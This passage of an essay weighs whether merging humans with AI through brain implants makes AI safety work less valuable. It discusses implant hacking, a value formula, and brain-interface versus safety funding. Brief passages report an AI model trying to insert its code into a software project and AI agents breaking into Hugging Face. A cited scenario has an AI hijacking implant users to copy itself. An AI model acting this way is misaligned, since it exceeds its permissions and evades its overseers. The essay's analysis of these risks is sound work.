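This doubt does little to help someone defending the merger argument, however. They assume that people can join with an AI so closely that the two act as one agent, which requires a device that reads and writes far more than attempted speech. If merging is possible, much of what Rafferty fears is probably possible too. Even if a merged person starts out with their own goals, a government could still take control of the device later.

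Rafferty considers several defences but thinks none of them is reliable. Countries could ban or stigmatise implants for healthy people, as treaties have done with landmines and chemical weapons. Companies could steer consumers towards devices that stay outside the skull and only read brain activity. Either policy might reduce the danger, but it would do so by preventing people from merging.

### Who can get into the implant

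Rafferty also makes the stranger suggestions that hackers might break into a dictator's implants to free the people wearing them, or that an electromagnetic pulse might disable every device in the area. This could work if the implants were only instruments of control, but someone who had merged with their implant and kept half their memories in it would lose those memories too. Implants that hackers could break into to free people would also be vulnerable to thieves.

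Doctors already discuss a version of this danger in deep brain stimulation, where it is called brainjacking. Many implants rely on wireless links and software updates, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that an attacker could use these to steal recordings of brain activity or change the stimulation. Regulators increasingly treat a medical device's security as part of its safety.

The attacker could also be an AI the person hadn't merged with. niplav argues that an AI with write access to someone's nervous system could more easily hijack that person and use them to start copies of itself on other computers. Mythos 5 tried to slip its code into a real software project, and an implant that accepts updates also depends on software projects. Merging would therefore give a hostile AI a new way to reach people, even if every implant worked as intended until somebody tampered with it.

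A single flaw could affect a great many people at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise this problem for a society of uploaded minds, where an attack on widely used software might kill large numbers of people, and an attacker who seized the hardware could replace someone with a mind loyal to the attacker. Musk's billions of symbiotes would have the same problem, because they couldn't keep one another in check if they all installed the same bad update at the same time.

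Some attackers wouldn't have to touch the device. In 2017 The Conversation published a reply to Musk that imagined an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces a day for security risks. Changing less than 1 percent of a picture can make a machine-learning system mistake a person for a bicycle, so a criminal might fool the implant with a small change in appearance that wouldn't fool an unaided guard. Models have improved a lot since 2017, but a merged person would still inherit the AI's weaknesses.

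The maker of an implant has access to it without breaking in. According to Rafferty, companies have a strong financial incentive to record their users' brain activity, if only to improve the product, and governments could demand the recordings, as they already demand other data from technology companies. The maker may also lose track of what its product is doing. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes brain-stimulation controllers that keep adjusting to the patient, and warns that they could gradually and unnoticed depart from the behaviour that regulators approved. If one did, neither the patient nor the doctor could look inside the controller's network to see why it had made a particular decision.

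The essay proposes sensible safeguards for medical devices:

- The implant, or a hub beside it, would decode the signals, and only simple commands would leave the device.
- Stimulation would stay within a range that regulators had approved in advance, and any departure would trigger a medical review.
- Doctors would keep every version of the software, so that they could go back to an earlier one.
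- Commercial devices would read only from the regions that produce movement, unless the patient had agreed to more.

Safeguards such as limiting what an implant reads and restoring earlier software would make a speech implant much safer, but most of them would also make merging harder or impossible. A merged AI would have to exchange thoughts with the brain, not just read simple commands from its movement regions. Restoring last month's software works well for an implant that treats tremor, but it might erase a month of a merged person's thinking. So engineers would need new ways to check a learning system that is part of a person, and they would need them most if merging succeeded.

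### Does safe AI have to come first?

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered proposals to control AI through laws, markets and good upbringing, much as society controls people. They concluded that it was better to work on creating safe AI than on fitting AI into society. They argued that some AIs might never adopt cooperative values, whatever their environment, so society would need strong enforcement to keep those AIs from gaining power. Even if AI improved gradually, it would eventually be too powerful for ordinary people or simple programs to police, so the enforcers would have to be advanced AIs that were reliably safe. Once somebody knew how to build safe AIs, they might also get a good outcome even if AI improved too suddenly for society to adjust.

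This conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to merging. Sotala and Yampolskiy say in a footnote that people might use technology to stay competitive with AI, and they discuss those proposals separately. They write that if people could raise their own abilities to match AI's, gains in AI's abilities would in principle not be a problem. Merged people could then do the policing.

Whether this exception helps depends on what makes the merged people so capable. If it is an AI model, they could be trusted as police only if that model was safe, so society would still need safe AIs to enforce its rules. The philosopher Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on niplav's essay, thought the idea of creating aligned AI through brain interfaces "quite dubious" because it basically requires an aligned AI to link with, which makes it superfluous.

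Calling the link "superfluous" is fair if its purpose is to make the AI safe. People might still want to link with an aligned AI for other reasons, such as thinking faster or feeling less left out. Shulman allowed for this and added that the aligned AI could provide the link later if people wanted it.

The conclusion applies only weakly to the AI models in present implants. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a speech implant in which a network turns brain recordings into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model assembles the sounds into sentences at 62 words a minute. It gets nearly a quarter of the words wrong. Users need such a device to be accurate and secure, but it can help a paralysed person speak without anyone first solving the alignment of superintelligence. The need for safety grows with the model's capability, and a merger that let people keep up with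 AI would require a very capable model.

Uploading is the exception, since an accurate upload runs on a copy of a human brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider it the most promising way to enhance people, partly because the biological part of anyone who stays partly biological limits their speed. Uploads might help control unsafe AIs until someone can build safe ones. But Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AIs to eventually outperform uploads at everything, so people would still eventually need safe AI. Research on uploading might also lead to advanced AI before the first upload.

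### How much of the value remains

How much less is safety work worth, then, to somebody who thinks merging may succeed? Let *m* be the probability that merging succeeds in time, which covers the first three premises. Let *r* be the share of safety work's value that survives success. The fourth and fifth premises amount to saying that *r* is small. Compared with a world in which merging was impossible, safety work keeps

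(1 − *m*) + *m*·*r*

of its value.

| Chance that merging succeeds in time | Nothing survives (*r* = 0) | Half survives (*r* = 0.5) | Most survives (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 50 percent | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80 percent | 20% | 60% | 84% |

If safety work would keep half its value after a successful merger, even certainty that merging will succeed would only halve the value of that work today. If it would keep none, merging would need a 50% chance of success to have the same effect, and the slow progress of implants makes a chance that high hard to defend.

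Nobody has measured *r*, but zero is not a plausible figure. If people could match any AI, some work would lose much of its point, such as planning for a world in which they can no longer understand what AI is doing. People would still need to monitor autonomous agents, secure the models inside implants and keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. A half seems a reasonable guess, and someone who has read Rafferty might guess higher. *r* could even exceed 1 if merging created more dangers than it removed.

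The formula treats *m* as independent of safety work. But a merged person keeps their own goals only if the AI part is aligned with them, so the chance of success depends on somebody having done the alignment work. Suppose merging has a 50 percent chance of success with that work and a 10 percent chance without it. Cutting the work because merging looked likely would then make merging much less likely to succeed. The formula omits this 40-point difference, which is part of the value of safety work.

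It also assumes that, apart from the effect of merging itself, safety work would be equally valuable whether or not merging arrived in time. This is doubtful, because merging is most likely to come too late if AI improves very fast, which is probably when safety work matters most. If the work is worth twice as much when merging comes too late, then even with *r* at zero, the chance of success would have to reach two-thirds, rather than a half, before safety work lost half its value.

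Merging might also make safety researchers better at their jobs. niplav suggests that brain interfaces could speed up their thinking, help them see what is going on inside an AI, and help neuroscientists learn more about the brain. If merged researchers got three times as much done, the second term in the formula would become 3*mr*. With *m* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, safety work would then be worth 110 percent of what it would be without merging. Sotala and Yampolskiy's uploaded research team could also do years of work before anyone else caught up, so it might not have to trade safety for speed.

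That gain would come only after the merger, though, which gives people a reason to leave some problems for later. If a question will take a merged researcher a week, an unmerged one might reasonably decide not to spend a year on it now. This only makes sense for problems that can wait, which excludes making the AI part safe enough to merge with. Safety researchers also wouldn't be the only ones to benefit. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that anything that makes people better at solving problems also makes dangerous technology easier to develop.

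## Whether the argument has moved money and attention

If people accepted the merger argument, some would presumably act on it. A donor might fund brain implants instead of safety research and explain that merging will make the research unnecessary. For the same reason, a company might move staff from alignment to brain interfaces, or a safety researcher might change jobs. Any of these would be good evidence that the argument has had an effect.

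Growth in brain-interface funding would not show that the argument has moved money, because investors have plenty of other reasons to back a device that helps blind people see or paralysed people type. Someone's decision to work on brain interfaces in the hope of merging would not show that AI safety had lost anything either, because that person might otherwise have designed video games.

### How much money there is

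PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion of funding for 31 companies since 2011, including some money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Neuralink accounts for $1.24 billion and Merge Labs for $252 million, together just over a third of the total. Musk and Altman helped to found these two companies, so any money attracted by the hope of merging with AI probably went to them. Even if that hope attracted every dollar they raised, nearly two-thirds of the total went to other companies.

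PL Neuro works in the industry and describes its coverage as partial, so its figures need checking. Its total for Neuralink is probably a little low, because for the years up to 2019 it counts only the $66 million in two regulatory filings. The *New York Times* reported in July 2019 that Neuralink had raised $158 million, $100 million of it from Musk. Counting the full $158 million would bring the total to about $1.34 billion. The three later rounds on the list match what Neuralink announced or filed at the time.

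OpenAI's announcement didn't give a sum for Merge Labs, so the figure comes from press reports. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), Bloomberg put the round at $252 million and a source told TechCrunch it was $250 million. For several other companies, PL Neuro lists both the company's own total and the one PL Neuro calculated.

| Company | PL Neuro's calculation | The company's own total |
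|---|---|---|
| Precision Neuroscience | $405 million | $430 million |
| Synchron | $325 million | $345 million |
| Paradromics | $85 million | $180 million, including federal funding |
| INBRAIN Neuroelectronics | $67 million | $68 million |

PL Neuro also leaves out rounds that it may already have counted under another name, or whose scope is unclear. For five of the companies, these rounds come to about $370 million. The true total is probably somewhat higher than $4.32 billion, but not several times higher.

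The newest figures for AI safety funding are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a website for making grants, lists what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

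These sums are rough. Manifund warns that it sometimes counts the same money twice, when one funder gives to another. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI. Its public database listed less than $300 million of grants by October, but the database omits at least one grant of $160 million. The totals also exclude what AI companies spend on in-house safety research.

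Based on the dated funding rounds in PL Neuro's data, brain-interface companies raised at least $1.0 billion in 2025, most of it Neuralink's, and at least $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2025 total is nearly twice what AI safety funders gave that year, and the 2026 total is about what they expected to give.

AI safety funding roughly tripled in a year, while brain-interface funding rose by about three-quarters. Even if only half of Coefficient's billion goes to AI, safety funding will have more than doubled. If the merger argument were drawing money away from safety, safety funding should have grown more slowly than brain-interface funding. Safety funding might have grown even faster if nobody had talked about merging, but the totals give no evidence of that.

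Longer-term figures support the same conclusion. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that all spending on AI safety in 2017 came to about $9 million. In August of that year, Neuralink reported raising $27 million. AI safety funding has since grown about two-hundredfold, while Musk and Altman were saying that people might merge with AI.

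### Why the totals aren't comparable

Comparing the money invested in Neuralink with the money spent on AI safety research is a poor way to judge society's priorities. Investors expect to make a profit, whereas a foundation that pays for safety research doesn't expect its money back. If Neuralink had never existed, its investors would mostly have bought shares in something else.

Much of the money also pays for ordinary medical work, which people can invest in without having an opinion about superintelligence. Science Corporation, co-founded by former Neuralink president Max Hodak, raised $400 million in November 2026. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reports that its main product is a chip that restores some vision to people with macular degeneration, an eye disease that mostly affects older people. The chip is already on sale in Germany, and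 the company wants approval to sell it in the United States. One of the investors was Tenet Healthcare, which runs hospitals. Precision Neuroscience raised $250 million in September to fund clinical programmes and bring its brain-surface array to market, according to *Precision Neuroscience Raised $250 Million Series D* (2026).

A Coefficient grant supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports this case and argues that money for such scrutiny increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies being investigated. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI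 both sell shares to the public, which Anthropic did in November. If Berger is even roughly right, the price of AI shares will affect safety budgets far more than anyone's views on merging with AI.

Neuralink's valuation is the largest figure in the news about brain interfaces, and it is weak evidence that the argument has moved money. In July 2026, investors were buying Neuralink shares at prices that valued the company at up to $42 billion, more than four times its valuation the year before, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. But the sellers were employees and early investors, so Neuralink received none of the money. The report attributes the rise to general enthusiasm for Musk's companies after his rocket company SpaceX went public.

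### Musk and OpenAI as funders

Musk has paid for both safety research and brain implants. In 2015 he gave ten million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose first round of grants supported 37 research projects. He helped to found Neuralink the next year, and by 2019 he had put ten times as much into it. He has often named the danger from AI as a reason for Neuralink's existence, so the hope of merging with AI clearly influenced where some of his money went.

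The argument may not have moved that money away from safety research. While Musk was setting up Neuralink, he was also giving tens of millions of dollars to OpenAI, then a non-profit that had promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. He also received shares for the money he put into Neuralink but not for his gift to the institute, so the ratio of ten to one is weak evidence of how he ranked the two. And since 2023 his company xAI has raised many times more than Neuralink has, in order to build AI that isn't joined to anybody, which would be odd if he believed that merging was the only real protection.

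OpenAI did not mention conflict, risk or alignment when it explained its investment in Merge Labs in January 2026, although Altman, who ran OpenAI, had written in 2017 that a merge was probably humanity's best hope of avoiding conflict with AI. The company argued that computing advances whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain interfaces are the next such advance. It also promised to work with Merge Labs on AI models for science, and expects AI to help interpret faint and noisy brain signals.

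Those are reasons for a software company to want a new input device. Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, and SiliconANGLE cites an August 2025 *Financial Times* report that he would not invest his own money.

OpenAI may have had a further motive that it preferred not to publish. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reported in *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional, early 2024) that most people he knew in Silicon Valley thought the merge was likely but felt uncomfortable discussing it much. He suspected that Altman had stopped talking about it because it was too much for the public. If Ball was right, a company's silence about merging is weak evidence that merging played no part in its decision.

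Even if OpenAI had a hidden motive for wanting a brain-interface company, that wouldn't show that it cut anything to pay for one. In the same year, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, was preparing its first grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. Manifund estimates that these grants will total $250 million in 2026, almost exactly the size of Merge Labs' funding round. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the foundation had not published a list of the grants by November.

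### From alignment to telepathy

Naomi Bashkansky is the best candidate for someone whom the idea of merging drew away from safety work. She resigned from OpenAI on 23 July 2026 and started the next day as a founding researcher at Conduit, a San Francisco company that wants to turn thoughts into text using a headset. Conduit has gathered about 10,000 hours of brain recordings from thousands of people but has not disclosed any funding, according to Sunil (2026) in *OpenAI researcher Naomi Bashkansky leaves company to build ‘telepathy’ at Conduit*.

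She previously spent a year and a half on OpenAI's model safety and alignment team, according to CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy*. 智东西's *00后天才少女官宣，已离开openAI加入脑机接口创企* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on her blog, adds that she advised the OpenAI Foundation on AI resilience and helped write the material that introduces new staff to advanced AI. Before that, she studied how language models drift from their instructions and how to interpret what happens inside neural networks.

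Bashkansky was plainly thinking about merging when she left OpenAI. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) quotes Musk on tight symbiosis and Altman on the coming conflict between two species. She imagines that by 2035 her AI will feel like a sixth sense and another limb, and borrows Musk's point that it will no longer be "other". She says Musk's 2017 interview with Wait But Why inspired one of Conduit's co-founders to go into neurotechnology. This is direct evidence that talk of merging has steered at least one career, though there is no sign that the co-founder would otherwise have worked on AI safety.

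Bashkansky's own reasons are more ordinary. 智东西 lists three: Conduit's vision, the people there, and the freedom to work on a whole problem, which it presents as the most important. At OpenAI, she felt, researchers could tackle only one piece of a problem inside a system that others had already built. At Conduit she could work on everything from handling brain signals to supplying training data. She could hold all three reasons without thinking that alignment has become less urgent. She also writes that society might choose to "pace ourselves" in deciding how superhuman to make AI, which suggests she doesn't think merging has removed the danger.

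The vision may have mattered more than this list suggests. She likes the idea of a future in which AI "directly empowers humans rather than replacing us", and someone who wants that future could see a thought-reading headset as a contribution to safety. But the headset she describes solves a communication problem. She writes that without it, using an AI would feel like talking to a powerful alien that is doing its best to help but isn't sure what she wants. Like Musk, she assumes the AI will want to help, and her former colleagues are trying to build an AI that does.

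Safety research lost a talented person when she moved, but it would be rash to infer a trend from that. 智东西 reports that several other people left OpenAI that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, and Miles Wang, a researcher who went into drug discovery. It concludes that their reasons all differed.

Kurzweil has also changed his work slightly. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to send tiny particles up the nose and into the brain, where a magnetic cap would control them. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil told the audience at the announcement that smartphones slow people's access to AI, and that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". He gave expansion, not protection,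 as his reason. He wasn't doing safety research before, so his appointment didn't divert any of his time from it.

### Dean Ball and the case against early rules

The merger argument could also affect safety policy without affecting funding. Someone might oppose a safety law by arguing that people and AI will soon merge. Ball's essay comes closer to this than anything Musk or Altman has written.

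Ball expects that everyone will soon have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred-person company, and so on. He thinks people will struggle to keep up with the resulting flood of information and invention, and he sees this as a bigger problem than whether AI will try to harm anybody. He proposes an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", probably through wearable devices, which avoid most of the medical and legal trouble of implants. He admits that nobody knows whether this will be enough, but warns that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try.

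He asks whether regulating an AI model in direct contact with your neurons would still seem like regulating an aeroplane, or more like regulating writing or thought. He wants the law to treat code and mathematics, within limits, as protected speech. He is "deeply skeptical of regulation, especially early on", and thinks officials should learn about the technology before they write rules for it.

The comparison with thought supports less than it seems to. Governments already regulate pacemakers, which are implanted in the body, and this isn't generally seen as an attack on personal freedom. A rule requiring a company to test a model before connecting it to people's brains would protect those people's thoughts from the company. Ball himself makes an exception for basic product and public safety. He also wants stronger legal protection for brain data and worries about whether people who refuse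 to merge will be able to opt out.

His scepticism about AI regulation rests mainly on his belief in free markets and limited government and his low opinion of the officials who would write the rules, and it depends little on merging. He thinks that hard limits on AI would require surveillance and force worldwide. A reader who shares those views has reason to distrust AI regulation even if brain interfaces never leave the laboratory, so it is hard to say how much his essay relies on the merger argument.

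Ball was the prominent policy writer who argued most openly for merging, but his later work makes it even harder to accuse him of neglecting safety. In 2025 he joined the White House staff and became the main drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opposed burdensome regulation, as one would expect from him, but it also called for a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems, led by the defence research agency DARPA with the National Science Foundation. Manifund lists a programme of this kind, called AI Forge, which offers American universities about $1.5 million for a year's work.

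### What surveys ask

Musk, Altman, Ball and Bashkansky are unusual, and the merger argument might be common among people who never publish anything. Surveys don't show whether it is, because the best-known ones cover brain implants and AI risk separately.

When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in late 2021 about implanted computer chips that would let people think faster and more accurately, 56 percent thought widespread use would be bad for society and 13 percent thought it would be good. The question was about enhancement, and someone could dislike the chips but still believe that merging would make AI safe. Still, the merger argument seems unlikely to be very popular among people who oppose the technology it depends on.

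The evidence on researchers is indirect too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 70 percent wanted safety research to get more priority than it did in 2023. The others may have thought current priorities were right, the danger was remote, or other problems mattered more. The survey can't show whether any of them were relying on a merger. But the merger argument can't have persuaded most AI researchers that safety deserves less attention, since most of them wanted it to get more.

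### When safety researchers take up neurotechnology

Influence has also run in the opposite direction, as people already worried about AI have become interested in the brain. Most of them want either alignment aid or enhancement because they think AI safety is urgent.

A 2022 proposal for "differential neurotechnology development" called for speeding up the protective uses of brain devices relative to the dangerous ones, an approach already familiar in AI safety. Rafferty's suggestion that companies should steer buyers towards devices that only read the brain follows the same reasoning. Both treat neurotechnology as another technology that needs careful handling, which adds to safety work instead of reducing it.

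The fullest plan for using neuroscience to help align AI is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and colleagues published in 2024. They note that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people usually explore the world safely and manage to cooperate. Studying how brains do this might therefore help engineers build AI systems that do the same. They consider training AI on recordings of brain activity, building detailed models of brains, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine the inner workings of artificial neural networks.

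AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, went further and changed its main cause. It had been spending some of its profits on brain-interface research, hoping to give people more control over their lives. As AI advanced, its leaders became more interested in alignment, and in 2023 they published a research agenda of approaches they thought others were neglecting. Their move is roughly the reverse of Bashkansky's. Neither case proves much alone, but anyone who cites hers as a sign that merging is pulling people out of safety work should also count AE Studio's.

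Other safety researchers favour enhancement because they are pessimistic about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, has argued for halting the development of more powerful AI and using the time to make some humans much more intelligent, so that they might solve what he thinks present researchers cannot. Like the merger argument, his proposal relies on the hope that more intelligent people could cope with AI. But he wants the halt to come first, and it is among the most drastic safety policies anyone has proposed.

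Yudkowsky now has some say over grants. Manifund lists him as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Another evaluator, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, works on ways to increase human intelligence. By November the scheme had not published its grants, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to intelligence enhancement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly pays for work on the risk of human extinction from AI, has come closest to a direct choice between the two uses of money. In 2026 it added a separate $2 million to $4 million round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". In its main round that year, it recommended $63 million, nearly twice the total for 2025. The new round is 3 to 6 percent of the size of the main one, and the fund set aside the same amount for climate change and for animal welfare. The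 fund had not announced the new round's recipients by November, and some of them may have nothing to do with brain interfaces.

That is a small sum, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added it in a year when its other grants were growing quickly. No funder discussed here has given merging as a reason to spend less on AI safety, and there is no evidence that the merger argument has diverted money from safety work.
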